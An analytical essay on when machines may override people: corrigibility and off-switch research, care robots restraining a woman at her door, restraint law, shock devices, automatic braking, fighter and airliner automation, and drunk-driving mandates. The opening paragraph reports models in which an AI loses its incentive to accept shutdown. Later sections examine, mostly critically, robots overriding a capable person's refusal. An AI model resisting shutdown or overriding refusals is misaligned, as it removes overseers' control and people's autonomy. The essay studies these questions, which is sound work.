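Later research has found more ways for this case for deference to fail. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) uses the same kind of model as Milli and colleagues, and describes situations in which programmers' errors about values remove a robot's incentive to obey an order to shut down. Garber and colleagues' *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when a person can't see everything the machine can, the machine's best policy is sometimes to avoid letting her switch it off, even if she is perfectly rational. In the 2026 paper on human empowerment discussed earlier, the robot aims to preserve people's power to pursue their own goals instead of working out what those goals are.

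### Whether a preference can stand in for permission

In Milli and colleagues' model, the woman's order is only evidence about what is good for her. A robot that already knew her values would learn nothing from "open this door" and would open it only if that was the best thing to do. But a patient has no right to refuse treatment if her doctor accepts her refusals only when he agrees with them.

The model also doesn't account for why her order is the one that counts. Under the model, if her daughter were a better judge of what would make the woman happy, the robot would have more reason to obey the daughter. Yet the woman is the one entitled to walk out of her own house, even if her daughter understands her better than she does. Similarly, the nurse who vaccinates a sleeping patient in the earlier example has good evidence of what the patient wants but no permission.

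*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, argues more broadly against basing a machine's conduct on people's preferences. It proposes that machines follow standards that suit their social roles and that the people affected could agree on. For a care robot, one such standard might be that a capable adult's refusal is final.

Defenders of preference models can reply that people value being obeyed, so designers should include obedience among the model's features. Milli and colleagues' simulations support this, since a robot without the feature would disobey too much. In the earlier example, if obeying the woman is worth an extra 3 points, the robot opens the door even when she is right only 55 per cent of the time, because −0.5 + 3 = 2.5.

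A large enough potential loss can still outweigh a fixed bonus. If she would lose 100 points instead of 6 by going out by mistake, the robot would keep the door shut even if she were right 90 per cent of the time (0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 100 + 3 = −3.4). Competent patients who refuse life-saving treatment also risk a very large loss if they are mistaken, and they are the people who most need the right to refuse.

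A designer could instead rank obedience above every other value. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks deference to human control above a machine's task in this way. This ranking would protect the lucid woman, but a robot that always obeyed would also open the door for the deluded one. The robot would need a separate test of whose orders are binding to treat the two women differently.

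Maximising obedience also has strange consequences. If the woman freezes to death tonight, she will give no more orders, so the robot could justify disobeying her now by the thousands of orders it would obey later. It could also obey more often by persuading her to give orders that are easy to follow. But obeying her next month would not give the robot permission to lock her in tonight after she has refused.

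A more careful designer could define the feature as never acting against a capable, informed and unpressured adult's refusal about her own life, and give it absolute priority. The model would then give the right answer for the lucid woman. But the definition would contain most of a theory of valid consent, which the designer would have taken from ethics and law. An engineer may not mind, since the robot would behave correctly, but it means that a robot cannot be relied on to discover the rules of consent just by learning what people prefer.

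Preference models also assign the decision to the wrong party when the woman lacks capacity. If her orders are unreliable, the robot gives them little weight and acts on its own estimate of what is good for her, instead of consulting her earlier instructions or someone who speaks for her.

A safer design would rule out certain actions before the robot compares the rest. Researchers have worked on a robot architecture with such constraints, which would, for example, stop a medication robot from emotionally manipulating a patient. At the front door, the robot could use its estimate of the woman's preferences to choose between making her tea and ringing her daughter, but not to justify locking her in. Its operator would still have to decide whether the ban on locking her in covers holding the door shut for the minute it takes her daughter to answer.

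## Restraint and force

The fourth premise of the argument for override is that the act is necessary and proportionate. English law sets the same two conditions for carers who restrain someone. That law was written with human carers in mind, and parts of it are hard to apply when the woman in the hallway is alone with a robot.

### What counts as restraint

Restraining a person means limiting her movement. Physical restraint uses hands, straps or barriers, and chemical restraint uses a drug, such as a sedative. Electrical restraint uses a current, either to lock her muscles, as a stun gun does, or to hurt her enough that she stops what she is doing. If a robot restrains someone by mistake, it can let go of her arm at once, but a sedative keeps working after people notice the mistake.

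Under section 6 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a carer restrains someone by using or threatening force to make her do something she resists, or by restricting her liberty of movement, whether or not she resists. The Act's official notes give as examples pulling someone away from the road, fastening her seat belt and sedating her for treatment. By this definition, the held door is restraint even if she never tries to open it.

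A US federal regulation on hospital patients' rights (42 CFR 482.13) defines restraint more narrowly, as anything that immobilises a patient or makes it harder for her to move her arms, legs, body or head freely. A drug counts as a restraint if staff use it to control her behaviour or movement and it is not a standard treatment for her condition. The regulation calls shutting her alone in a room she can't leave "seclusion" and sets similar rules for it. Federal guidance on the regulation treats stun guns and cattle prods as weapons, which hospital staff may not use to restrain patients.

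A machine can also use force without confining anyone. A rehabilitation robot might keep bending a patient's arm after she wants to stop. HRI Value Compass holds that such a robot should follow the patient's pace and respond to her commands.

### Necessity, least restriction and proportionality

Restraint is necessary if the person would otherwise come to harm, and it is the least restrictive option if nothing gentler would work. Restraint can meet both conditions and still be disproportionate. Suppose the woman is going out for a minute without gloves, and only a grip hard enough to break her wrist would stop her. Nothing gentler would keep her fingers warm, but the grip would be disproportionate because a broken wrist is far worse than cold fingers.

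The English Act requires the carer to believe, on reasonable grounds, that restraint is necessary to prevent harm to the person herself. The restraint must also be proportionate to how likely and how serious that harm is. Elsewhere the Act requires carers to consider less restrictive options. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *Law and Guidance in relation to restraint*, the carer must also reasonably believe that the person lacks capacity for the decision and that the act is in her best interests. A carer who meets these conditions has a defence if sued for battery or false imprisonment.

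This defence does not cover depriving someone of their liberty, which needs separate legal authority. The charity Mind's guidance on the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* gives the example of a carer, Sarah, who stops Amir from leaving the house alone because of the traffic. This might already deprive him of his liberty, and tying him to a chair would be unreasonable restraint. If the robot held the door shut for two minutes, it would be restraining the woman, but doing so every night would probably deprive her of her liberty.

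The American regulation allows restraint only to protect the immediate physical safety of the patient, staff or others, and only when gentler measures would not work. Staff may not use it for discipline or convenience. A doctor or other licensed practitioner must order it, and staff must end it as soon as possible, even if the order has not expired. For violent or self-destructive behaviour, an order for an adult lasts at most four hours unless renewed, and a trained clinician must see the patient in person within the first hour.

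### What a human carer has to do

Several of these requirements assume that a person is present or is making a decision about this patient on this occasion.

| Requirement | What someone has to do |
|---|---|
| Reasonable belief that restraint is necessary (English Act) | Form a belief about this woman tonight |
| An order, but never a standing order (American regulation) | Decide that this patient needs restraint this time |
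| Face-to-face evaluation within an hour (American regulation) | See her, talk to her and judge how she is reacting |
| Release at the earliest possible time (American regulation) | Notice that the danger has passed, and stop |

The ban on standing orders is especially hard to reconcile with automated restraint. A doctor may not leave instructions to tie a patient down whenever the patient becomes agitated, because nobody would then decide whether he needs it on a given night. A program that holds the door shut whenever its estimated probability of delirium passes 80 per cent is the same kind of instruction. The regulation applies to hospitals rather than private houses, but the reason for the ban is at least as strong in a house where no nurse is on duty.

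It is also unclear whose belief would count under the English Act. The robot may have no beliefs, and the operator's staff may be asleep. The operator could argue that it reasonably believed its program to be accurate, but that belief is about customers in general, not about this woman, whose friend may be waiting at the station.

The brief hold suggested earlier, which lasts only until someone answers a call, fits the law better. Care England's *Care Planning Tool* advises that in an emergency a carer may restrain a person who seems to lack capacity, as briefly and as little as possible, until someone can assess her. A nurse on a video call could make that assessment and order the robot to let go. The robot also needs a rule for what to do if no nurse answers within two minutes, and a rule to keep holding would remove the time limit.

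A person who is present may still fail to look, listen or stop. WVXU's *It was supposed to be a haven for troubled teens* (2026), published with the Marshall Project, reports that young people at the Fox Run Center in Ohio endured long, painful holds and medically unnecessary sedative injections. Many of the episodes appear to be missing from the state's oversight records. Staff could also do too little. One girl remembers a staff member watching her and a friend leave in a snowstorm in January 2022 and telling them to go if they wanted to. She crossed a highway barefoot and ended up in hospital.

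A robot could at least record every hold and send the record to an inspector, so that nobody could hide one. That is an advantage over Fox Run, but the record would come too late to help the person during the hold.

### Sharkey and Sharkey on robots that prevent harm

Noel Sharkey and Amanda Sharkey, of the University of Sheffield, discussed restraint by robots in *The Crying Shame of Robot Nannies* (2010) and *Granny and the Robots* (2012). It seems plainly right for a robot to stop a child or an older person from coming to harm, but the robot has to recognise danger to do so. Permission to prevent harm therefore includes permission to decide which activities are dangerous. A robot allowed to stop a child from running in front of a car might, on the same grounds, stop her from climbing a tree, and one allowed to turn an older man back from a busy road might keep him off a stepladder. The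 Sharkeys feared that this could gradually lead to authoritarian robots.

This slippery slope argument can be read in two ways. One reading is that no principle separates the car from the tree. That version is weak, because a designer doesn't have to give the robot a general power to prevent danger. The designer could let it block someone's path only when a moving vehicle is about to hit her, and for no more than five seconds. The robot would then need to detect vehicles, but it wouldn't need to assess trees.

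The argument may instead be the more plausible claim that designers who start with the car will go on to the tree. If an older customer falls from a stepladder, her family may ask why the robot let her climb it, and the company can add stepladders to the list in its next update. Customers who climb safely give the company no comparable reason to remove stepladders from the list. An operator could limit these additions by requiring outside approval for each one and by letting each permission expire unless someone renews it.

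Nobody knows yet how far designers would go. The Austrian Bioethics Commission's *Robots in the Care of Older People* (2018) noted that hardly any studies had looked at how older people use such robots in real life, so much of the debate was speculation. It also recorded a fear that older people would feel like objects, pushed around by a machine without being asked.

The Sharkeys' two examples also need different limits. Parents have authority to decide which risks a young child may take, so they can give the robot a list of activities to stop, although a child who never climbs anything will not learn to climb. An older adult's children have no such authority while she can decide for herself, so she would have to write the list and could leave climbing stepladders off it.

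### Defence of others

Protecting other people from the woman at the front door requires neither her consent nor proof that she lacks capacity. English law allows a person to use reasonable force to defend someone else. The restraint provisions of the Mental Capacity Act cover only harm to the person who lacks capacity, so a carer who restrains her to protect a neighbour would need another justification.

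Suppose the woman, in her delirium, mistakes her daughter for a burglar and swings a poker at her. The robot may surely take the poker, but the woman's delirium still affects how much force it may use, because she isn't to blame for the attack.

Philosophers disagree about how much an attacker's responsibility matters. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in "Self-Defense" (1991) that people may use even lethal force against an innocent person who would otherwise kill them, because their right not to be killed doesn't depend on whether the attacker is at fault. Jeff McMahan holds that a person loses her own protection against defensive force only if she is morally responsible for the threat. The two views agree about taking the poker, but they would differ if the robot could save the daughter from a broken arm only by breaking her mother's.

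The robot has less excuse for violence than a human guard would. A guard may hit back to save his own life, but damage to the robot can be repaired, so it can stand between the two women and take the blow from the poker. It can also often act on an object instead of a person. If the woman means to drive, disabling her car protects everyone on the road and leaves her free to walk.

The same restraint may protect both the restrained person and those around him. VQR's *Profound Autism, Visible* (2026) describes Luke Cullen, bruised from punching himself in the face, lying in an Illinois hospital with his hands strapped to the bed rails so that he doesn't attack the nurses or his mother, who is covered in bite marks. Restraining him doesn't require his consent while he is about to attack someone. If the straps stay on when he is alone, to stop him from hitting himself, the justification becomes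 his own protection and has to meet the tests for that.

### A machine that shocked people for hitting their heads

The Self-Injurious Behavior Inhibiting System (SIBIS) was an automatic device from the 1980s for people who hit or banged their heads. According to NASA, a charity for autistic children, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and a Florida company developed it using wireless signalling from the space programme.

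The patent *Self-injurious behavior inhibiting system* (Google Patents) describes a small accelerometer on an elastic headband. When the accelerometer detects a blow, it sends a radio signal to a module worn on an arm or leg, which gives the person a brief electric shock. Earlier devices used a bulky helmet and wires, which restricted what the person could do.

SIBIS differs from the implanted defibrillator described earlier, whose shock directly corrects a dangerous heart rhythm. A SIBIS shock came after the blow, so it couldn't prevent the injury that triggered it. It could prevent the next one only because the person disliked the shock. The treatment worked through pain, or at least discomfort, so better engineering could not have removed it as a side effect.

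*Clinical evaluation of the self-injurious behavior inhibiting system (SIBIS)* (Linscheid, Iwata and colleagues, 1990) reported on five people with severe, long-standing self-injury that nobody had been able to manage. Each hit their head or face hard. After a blow, SIBIS or a therapist gave them a mild, brief shock. To check whether the shocks caused any change, the researchers withdrew the treatment and then restored it, or started it at different times in different conditions. The blows quickly became less frequent and almost stopped.

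Such designs can give good evidence about cause even with five people, because they compare each person with himself. They give much weaker evidence about whether the effect lasts. The abstract of a follow-up study of one woman, reproduced by Behaviorist Book Club, reports that her self-injury increased again until staff used the device more consistently. When a treatment that works by being unpleasant stops working, its users may be tempted to make it stronger. Another study of a single patient compared SIBIS's current of 3.5 milliamps with one of 18.5 milliamps.

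People with intellectual disabilities this severe can rarely give valid consent to such a treatment, so the decision usually falls to parents or guardians. The developers reported that people who wore an earlier version felt safe with it and struggled to keep it when staff took it off. If that is right, it is evidence that those people preferred wearing it, and a guardian should give it weight. But preferring a treatment does not amount to consenting to it, as the example of the sleeping patient showed.

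SIBIS had one of the narrow limits that might answer the Sharkeys' objection. It delivered a shock when an accelerometer on a headband detected a blow to the head. The sensor might also respond to an accidental bump, such as hitting a low doorway, but it couldn't detect swearing, whereas staff with a remote control can shock someone for anything they see or hear.

### The American dispute over shock devices

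The Judge Rotenberg Educational Center, a residential institution in Massachusetts, is the only place in the United States known to still use shock devices on people with disabilities to control their behaviour. Staff trigger the shocks by remote control, so the dispute about the center concerns human judgement as well as the shocks.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned shock devices for self-injurious or aggressive behaviour in March 2020. In *Banned Devices; Electrical Stimulation Devices for Self-Injurious or Aggressive Behavior* (2020), the agency concluded that the devices posed an unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury, and it did not think better labelling could correct this. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, this was only the third time the FDA had banned a medical device.

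The center and some residents' families challenged the ban, and a federal appeals court overturned it in July 2021. According to Citeline's *Court Blocks FDA’s Attempt To Ban Electroshock Device*, the court held that the FDA could not ban a device for some uses while leaving it on the market for others, because that interfered with the practice of medicine. The court did not find the devices safe. The full court refused to rehear the case that December.

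In December 2022, Congress changed the law so that the FDA could ban a device for a particular use. A separate bill to ban the shocks outright had passed the House of Representatives that year but failed in the Senate, according to Mother Jones' *FDA may finally make it illegal to shock autistic kids as punishment* (2026). Massachusetts' highest court ruled in September 2023 that the center could continue the shocks. The FDA proposed a new ban in March 2024 and estimated then that about 50 people had treatment plans that allowed shocks.

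Disability Scoop's *FDA May Finalize Ban On Shock Devices* (2026) reported that the FDA expected to issue a final rule in May 2026. The agency made no decision that month and appears to have made none by early October, so the center can still use the devices.

### The families' case and the case against

The families' case is strong because some people injure themselves so badly. *Self-Injury in Autism Spectrum Disorder and Intellectual Disability* cites an analysis of adults who hit their own heads with the force of a boxer's punch. According to the Autism Research Institute, others have blinded themselves or bitten off their fingers. The parents' association at the center calls the shocks a "life saving treatment of last resort", according to Disability Scoop's *Court Throws Out FDA Ban On Shock Devices* (2021). For some people the alternative may be years of heavy sedation or physical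 restraint. A parent could reasonably think that a few two-second shocks would harm a daughter less than a life spent drugged or strapped down.

According to the FDA, the evidence that the shocks work is weak, and their risks include burns, tissue damage, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. Gentler treatments have also improved. Clinicians now usually start by finding out what prompts the self-injury. If a boy hits his head when a room gets noisy, they can make the room quieter and teach him a way to ask for quiet. *Molecular Pathways, Neural Circuits and Emerging Therapies for Self-Injurious Behaviour* describes such behavioural treatment as the cornerstone of care, but adds that severe cases still lack good enough options.

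Consent is also a problem. The center says it needs approval from a resident's family and a judge before using the device. Shain Neumeier, a lawyer who has represented former residents, argued in Axios' *Court overturns FDA ban on school's use of electric shock devices* (2021) that many of them cannot consent for themselves, and compared the approach to training a dog. A judge's approval is a serious safeguard, but it covers a plan under which staff decide on each shock, much like the standing orders that American hospitals may not use for restraint.

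WGBH (2020) reported that, after investigations in 2005 and 2006, New York State's education department found that the center's staff had used shocks within such a plan for nagging, swearing and untidy appearance. Those findings don't prove that staff do the same today. But no parent defends shocks for untidiness as lifesaving, and going from shocks for head-banging to shocks for untidiness is the kind of slide the Sharkeys feared from robots, although here people made the decisions.

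The families may be right about a small number of residents whose injuries would otherwise kill or blind them. Even for them, necessity and proportionality require someone to establish that gentler treatment has failed and to check regularly that the shocks still help. The center is poorly placed to judge this by itself because, according to Disability Rights California, it also manufactures the devices.

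## Who has the last word between a pilot or driver and the machine

The fifth premise requires that someone be able to stop the machine. For the woman at the front door, this could be a nurse on a video call. Nobody has time for a call when a car is about to hit a lorry or an aircraft is about to hit a hillside, so the only person who could stop the machine is usually the one it is overriding.

### Warning a driver or braking for her

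A common principle in engineering is that people must always have final authority over automation. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, used probabilities to argue that safety sometimes requires a machine to take control without being asked.

In one of their cases, the car ahead brakes hard and the driver behind does nothing. A computer has to recognise both that the situation is unsafe and that she isn't braking. It then either sounds a warning or applies the brakes itself. Let *u* be the probability that it recognises the danger, *n* the probability that it recognises her inaction, and *r* the probability that she responds to a warning in time. The chances of preventing the accident are

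with a warning: *u* × *n* × *r*

with automatic braking: *u* × *n*.

With the invented values *u* = 0.95, *n* = 0.98 and *r* = 0.8, a warning prevents the crash with a probability of 0.745 and automatic braking with a probability of 0.931. In 1,000 such emergencies, braking would prevent about 186 more crashes than a warning.

The difference between warning and braking comes entirely from *r*, the probability that the driver responds in time. A warning would work as well as braking if she always responded in time, and would be useless if she were unconscious. In this model, her incapacity matters only because it lowers *r*, so the computer doesn't need to work out whether she is drunk, asleep or distracted.

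The computer can also detect danger where there is none. If it does so with probability *f*, it intervenes wrongly with probability *f* × *n*, whether it warns or brakes. If *f* = 0.01, this happens in about one safe situation in 100. A false warning is annoying, but sudden braking on a clear road may cause the car behind to run into her.

Inagaki and Sheridan don't put a price on these mistakes, but their formulas make it possible to work out when braking is worthwhile. Suppose the computer assesses 1,000 safe situations for every real emergency. It then intervenes wrongly about 9.8 times per emergency, and braking prevents an extra 0.186 crashes. Braking is better than warning only if the extra harm of each false braking is less than about 2 per cent of the harm of a crash. (Base rates come under "How reliable a diagnosis must be before a machine acts on it".)

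The computer could make fewer mistakes by waiting for more information. But a warning must come early enough for the driver to react, whereas automatic braking can start later. A designer who insists on warnings must therefore accept more false alarms.

The model assumes that the computer's two judgements fail independently and that braking by the computer always works. A single fault could affect both judgements, and a car on ice may hit the lorry even if the computer brakes.

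### Stopping a driver from changing lanes

In Inagaki and Sheridan's other case, the driver is about to move into a lane where a faster car is approaching from behind. The computer infers her intention, for instance because she is glancing at the side mirror more often. It can warn her, stiffen the steering wheel, or ignore her steering for a while. Inagaki and Sheridan call stiffening the wheel "soft protection", because she can overcome it by turning harder, and they call ignoring her steering "hard protection". In the terms used earlier, soft protection is overridable and hard protection is final.

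The table uses invented values. The computer recognises her intention with probability 0.9 and the danger with probability 0.95. She gives up the lane change with probability 0.8 after a warning and 0.9 when the wheel stiffens. The computer mistakes a safe lane for an unsafe one with probability 0.02.

| Response | Chance of preventing the crash | Chance of obstructing a safe lane change | Effect of a mistake |
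|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 0.684 | 0.018 | She is annoyed |
| Stiff wheel | 0.770 | 0.018 | She has to turn harder |
| Steering ignored | 0.855 | 0.018 | She cannot change lanes |

Ignoring her steering is always at least as good at preventing this crash, whatever the values. Inagaki and Sheridan describe the harm of ignoring it by mistake as losing the chance of a proper lane change, which understates the harm if she is swerving to avoid a child. They also doubt that these mistakes will be easy to reduce, because engineers tend to prefer false alarms to missed dangers and no single threshold suits drivers of different skill.

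In driving-simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan cite, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept a computer that ignored their steering. The computer never made a mistake in these experiments, so errors cannot explain the drivers' reluctance. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine do something they have failed to do, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want.

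Holding the front door shut is the kind of intervention that people resist. A robot could copy the stiff steering wheel by making the door heavy but letting the woman push it open. Whether she got out would then depend on her strength and determination rather than her capacity, so the door could stop a lucid woman who was frail and let a determined, delirious one through.

The law has traditionally favoured the driver. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires every driver to have their vehicle under control in all circumstances. In *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour*, Inagaki (2011) points out that warnings are fully compatible with this rule, but machines that act on their own decisions are not. Guidelines from a Japanese government and industry project on safer cars require assistance systems to let the driver override them.

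That requirement is of little use during emergency braking, which is over within a few seconds. The driver would have to notice the braking, judge it mistaken and override it in that time.

Japanese regulators also worried that drivers would pay less attention if a car could brake for them. Partly for this reason, carmakers at first designed automatic brakes to soften collisions rather than prevent them. Inagaki doubts that drivers would rely on emergency braking, because it acts so briefly and rarely that they would be risking their lives for almost no benefit. His argument applies less well to systems that control speed for hours, since relying on those lets a driver rest or think about something else.

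American regulators have accepted automatic braking in principle but may delay requiring it. In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets vehicle safety standards, proposed postponing its requirement for new cars from September 2029 to September 2031, as Perez reported in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026). The agency's administrator said the technology had not progressed as much as expected.

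### A fighter that pulls itself up

A fighter pilot can black out in a hard turn, when acceleration drains blood from the brain. Such blackouts, disorientation and flying a working aircraft into the ground account for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020), a sponsored Defense One article citing Air Force statistics.

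The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. When only an immediate manoeuvre will prevent a crash, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot. It doesn't check whether the pilot is conscious, so it can't misjudge the pilot's condition. It responds the same way whether the pilot has blacked out or is awake but hasn't noticed a mountain.

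The version of Auto GCAS for the newer F-35 prompts the pilot to act and takes temporary control if the pilot does not respond, according to Host's *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*.

The engineers who developed Auto GCAS had three priorities, in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions came last because fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose and would probably switch off a system that kept interrupting them. Auto GCAS therefore takes over only after a capable pilot would normally have pulled up, which would be too late for a warning.

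Defence Blog reports that the pilot also has an override. An unconscious pilot cannot use it, but a conscious one can stop a mistaken manoeuvre if there is time. The system's late activation protects the pilot's authority more effectively than the override does, because it makes conflicts between pilot and machine rare.

The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, counted ten pilots and nine aircraft saved by the system by May 2020, according to Defence Blog. Before the system entered service, DefenceTalk reported a forecast that it would save ten people and 14 aircraft over the rest of the F-16's life. Lockheed Martin has an interest in a high count, and some of the pilots might have recovered by themselves. The system's role is less doubtful when the pilot was unconscious, as a trainee with the call sign "Ocho" was when it saved him.

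The U.S. Air Force also describes a 2001 crash that killed a test pilot, Major Aaron George, and a photographer, Judson Brohmer. Their aircraft didn't have the system, and the commander of George's old squadron said it could have saved them.

### How MCAS overpowered two crews

The Boeing 737 MAX airliner had a program that could also move the aircraft against its pilots' wishes. Boeing had fitted larger engines farther forward than on earlier 737s, which made the nose more likely to rise in some steep manoeuvres. The program, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

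MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down during an ordinary climb. The pilots could raise it with switches on their control columns, but MCAS could push it down again about five seconds after they released the switches.

On 29 October 2018, the crew of Lion Air Flight 610 countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after its crew also struggled to counter MCAS, and 157 people died.

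MCAS responded to false data about the aircraft, not to any assessment of the pilots, and two capable crews had to counteract it. The accidents also show a problem with treating false interventions as isolated, unlikely events. While a sensor is broken, the same error can recur every few seconds, so overruling the machine once is not enough.

In principle, the pilots had the last word, because two cockpit switches cut the power to the stabiliser's motor. A different crew had used them to save the same Lion Air aircraft the evening before it crashed. But Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed, so the crew of Flight 610 had to work out what was happening while dealing with a stall warning and conflicting airspeed readings. In a 2021 agreement with American prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the aviation regulator about MCAS and that, as a result,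 manuals and training materials for American airlines lacked information about it.

After the first crash, Boeing told airlines about MCAS and reminded pilots how to cut the power to the motor that moves the stabiliser. The Ethiopian crew cut the power, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser's manual wheel. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

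For the switch to help, pilots had to know about MCAS, recognise quickly that it was acting and still be able to fly the plane after disabling it. On older 737s, they could more simply stop the motor from pushing the nose down by pulling back on the control column. Boeing had disabled that response while MCAS was operating, because MCAS had to work when a pilot was pulling back.

Boeing's redesign restored much of the pilots' authority. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and never moves the stabiliser so far that the pilots can't counter it with the column. US regulators let the aircraft fly again in November 2020.

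The accidents count against one advantage that Inagaki and Sheridan see in automatic control. They point out that a driver who doesn't intend to change lanes won't notice if the computer silently blocks her steering by mistake, so the mistake needn't bother her. But if nobody has told her that the computer can do this, she won't understand what has happened when it mistakenly blocks her when she does want to change lanes.

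### Autoland and the crew who let it fly

Garmin Autoland, which American regulators first approved in 2020, lands small aircraft when the pilot cannot. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, and it can start by itself if the pilot stops responding. It chooses an airport, uses a synthetic voice to tell air traffic control what it is doing, lands, and stops on the runway. A pilot can cancel it by pressing the autopilot disconnect button.

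Pressing the button to cancel Autoland shows only that someone is conscious, as with the wearable defibrillator. A pilot who is short of oxygen may be conscious but confused, and quite sure that nothing is wrong, and can still cancel it.

On December 20, 2025, a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Garmin's Autoland system took control, announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio and landed the plane at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. Garmin reported this as the first use of Autoland in a real emergency.

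The aircraft's operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said the announcement was wrong. By its account, both pilots had put on their oxygen masks and could still fly, but they left Autoland in control because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and didn't know why the cabin had lost pressure. If this account is right, the machine's diagnosis was a false positive, but Autoland did not override the pilots in the full sense. They knew what it was doing and could have stopped it, so by leaving it on they delegated the landing to it.

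The operator's account is plausible, but the operator has an interest in protecting its pilots' reputation. Even if the account is accurate, the flight shows only that Autoland can land an aircraft in a real emergency. It is not evidence of how well the system recognises incapacity, or of what happens when a confused pilot disagrees with it.

### The American law on impaired driving

In 2021, the United States Congress decided that new cars should be able to stop drunk people from driving. Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act gave regulators three years to write a safety standard requiring this. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, sets out what the law demands. A car must do at least one of two things:

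- monitor how the driver performs, accurately identify whether she "may be impaired", and prevent or limit driving if it detects impairment;
- accurately detect whether her blood alcohol is at or above the legal limit, normally 0.08 per cent, and prevent or limit driving if it is.

The detection has to be passive, which NHTSA takes to mean that it works without any direct action by the people in the car. A driver would not have to blow into a tube, as people convicted of drunk driving often must before their cars will start.

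The blood-alcohol option is much clearer than the impairment option. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), a notice asking for public comment, concedes that engineers have no clear and consistent definition of "impairment". The term could cover drink, drugs, tiredness, distraction or a medical emergency. The right response also depends on the cause, since an alarm may bring a distracted driver's attention back to the road but cannot sober up a drunk driver. The words "may be impaired" are also a problem, because they could accurately describe almost any tired parent.

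Engineers are working on several methods:

- sensors that sample the air in the car for alcohol on the driver's breath;
- touch sensors that shine light into the skin to estimate blood alcohol;
- cameras that track the driver's eyes and face;
- software that detects drifting or swerving.

The *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026), published by the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving, claims that suitable technology already exists, but NHTSA's reviews found no commercially available system that detected alcohol impairment both accurately and passively. Some American states have tested a breath sensor in official vehicles, but drivers have to direct their breath at it. Both claims can be true only if "exists" includes prototypes, and prototypes would not be enough for a law that applies to every new car.

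### Mistakes over 227 billion trips

Americans make an estimated 227 billion car trips a year. NHTSA warned that even a system with 99.9 per cent accuracy could make millions to tens of millions of mistakes annually, counting both the sober drivers it stopped and the drunk ones it missed. NHTSA's estimate seems too low, because 0.1 per cent of 227 billion is 227 million. Even at 99.99 per cent accuracy, a system would make about 23 million mistakes. NHTSA knows of no technology that is claimed to come close to even 99.9 per cent.

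Even a very accurate system for stopping drunk drivers could stop more sober drivers than drunk ones. NHTSA cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. If a system correctly classified 99.9 per cent of both drunk and sober drivers, it would stop about 127 million impaired trips and 227 million sober ones, so only about 36 per cent of its interventions would be correct. At 99.99 per cent accuracy, about 85 per cent would be correct.

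Even so, the system might be worthwhile. NHTSA counted 12,429 deaths in 2023 in crashes involving a driver at or above the legal alcohol limit, about 30 per cent of all road deaths. Section 24220 cites an estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, that the technology could prevent more than 9,400 deaths a year. That figure assumes that nearly every car has a working system, which would take well over a decade after the first new cars were fitted with it.

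At 99.9 per cent accuracy, there would be about 24,000 false interventions for each life saved. NHTSA values preventing a death at about $14.1 million, so the benefit would outweigh the false interventions if each one cost a sober driver less than about $580 on average. The calculation ignores the cost of the equipment, but also the injuries the system would prevent. Many false interventions would cost no more than a taxi fare, but the harm to someone fleeing a violent partner could be far greater.

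Some drivers could also face far more mistakes than the average. If mistakes were evenly spread, each of America's roughly 240 million licensed drivers would experience about one a year. But a camera that treats drooping eyelids as a sign of drunkenness might stop the same healthy stroke survivor every morning. Blaze Media's *A federal 'kill switch' for your car is coming*, an opinion article against the law, argues that tiredness, prescription medicines, diabetes and neurological disorders could cause false alarms. It offers no error rates, but the concern is reasonable for systems that judge people by how they look or steer.

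The harm a machine's mistake does depends partly on when the machine intervenes. A car that won't start may leave its owner stranded, but one that stops in a traffic lane could kill her. NHTSA thinks preventing a car from moving is probably effective before a trip, and it is still studying what to do once the car is in motion. One of its projects concerns a dashboard warning light. The light would prevent few crashes by Inagaki and Sheridan's formula, because people who have already decided to drive drunk are unlikely to heed it.

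### The "kill switch" objection

Opponents call the technology a "kill switch", and some claim it would let the government control people's cars. The Independent's *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers* quotes an industry executive who replies that there is no switch, no government control and no data sharing. He is right that the law creates no remote control. But Mondaq's *The Government Mandated “Kill Switch” Coming To A Vehicle Near You* (2026) points out that the law doesn't specify who may receive the data or how long they may keep it, so his assurance about sharing is premature.

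Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, makes a better version of the objection, arguing that even a car acting alone could become "your judge, your jury, and your executioner". In his example, a mother swerves in a snowstorm to avoid a neighbour's pet, and her car wrongly classifies her as impaired and disables itself. A system that measures alcohol would not do this, but the law also permits systems that assess driving, which could.

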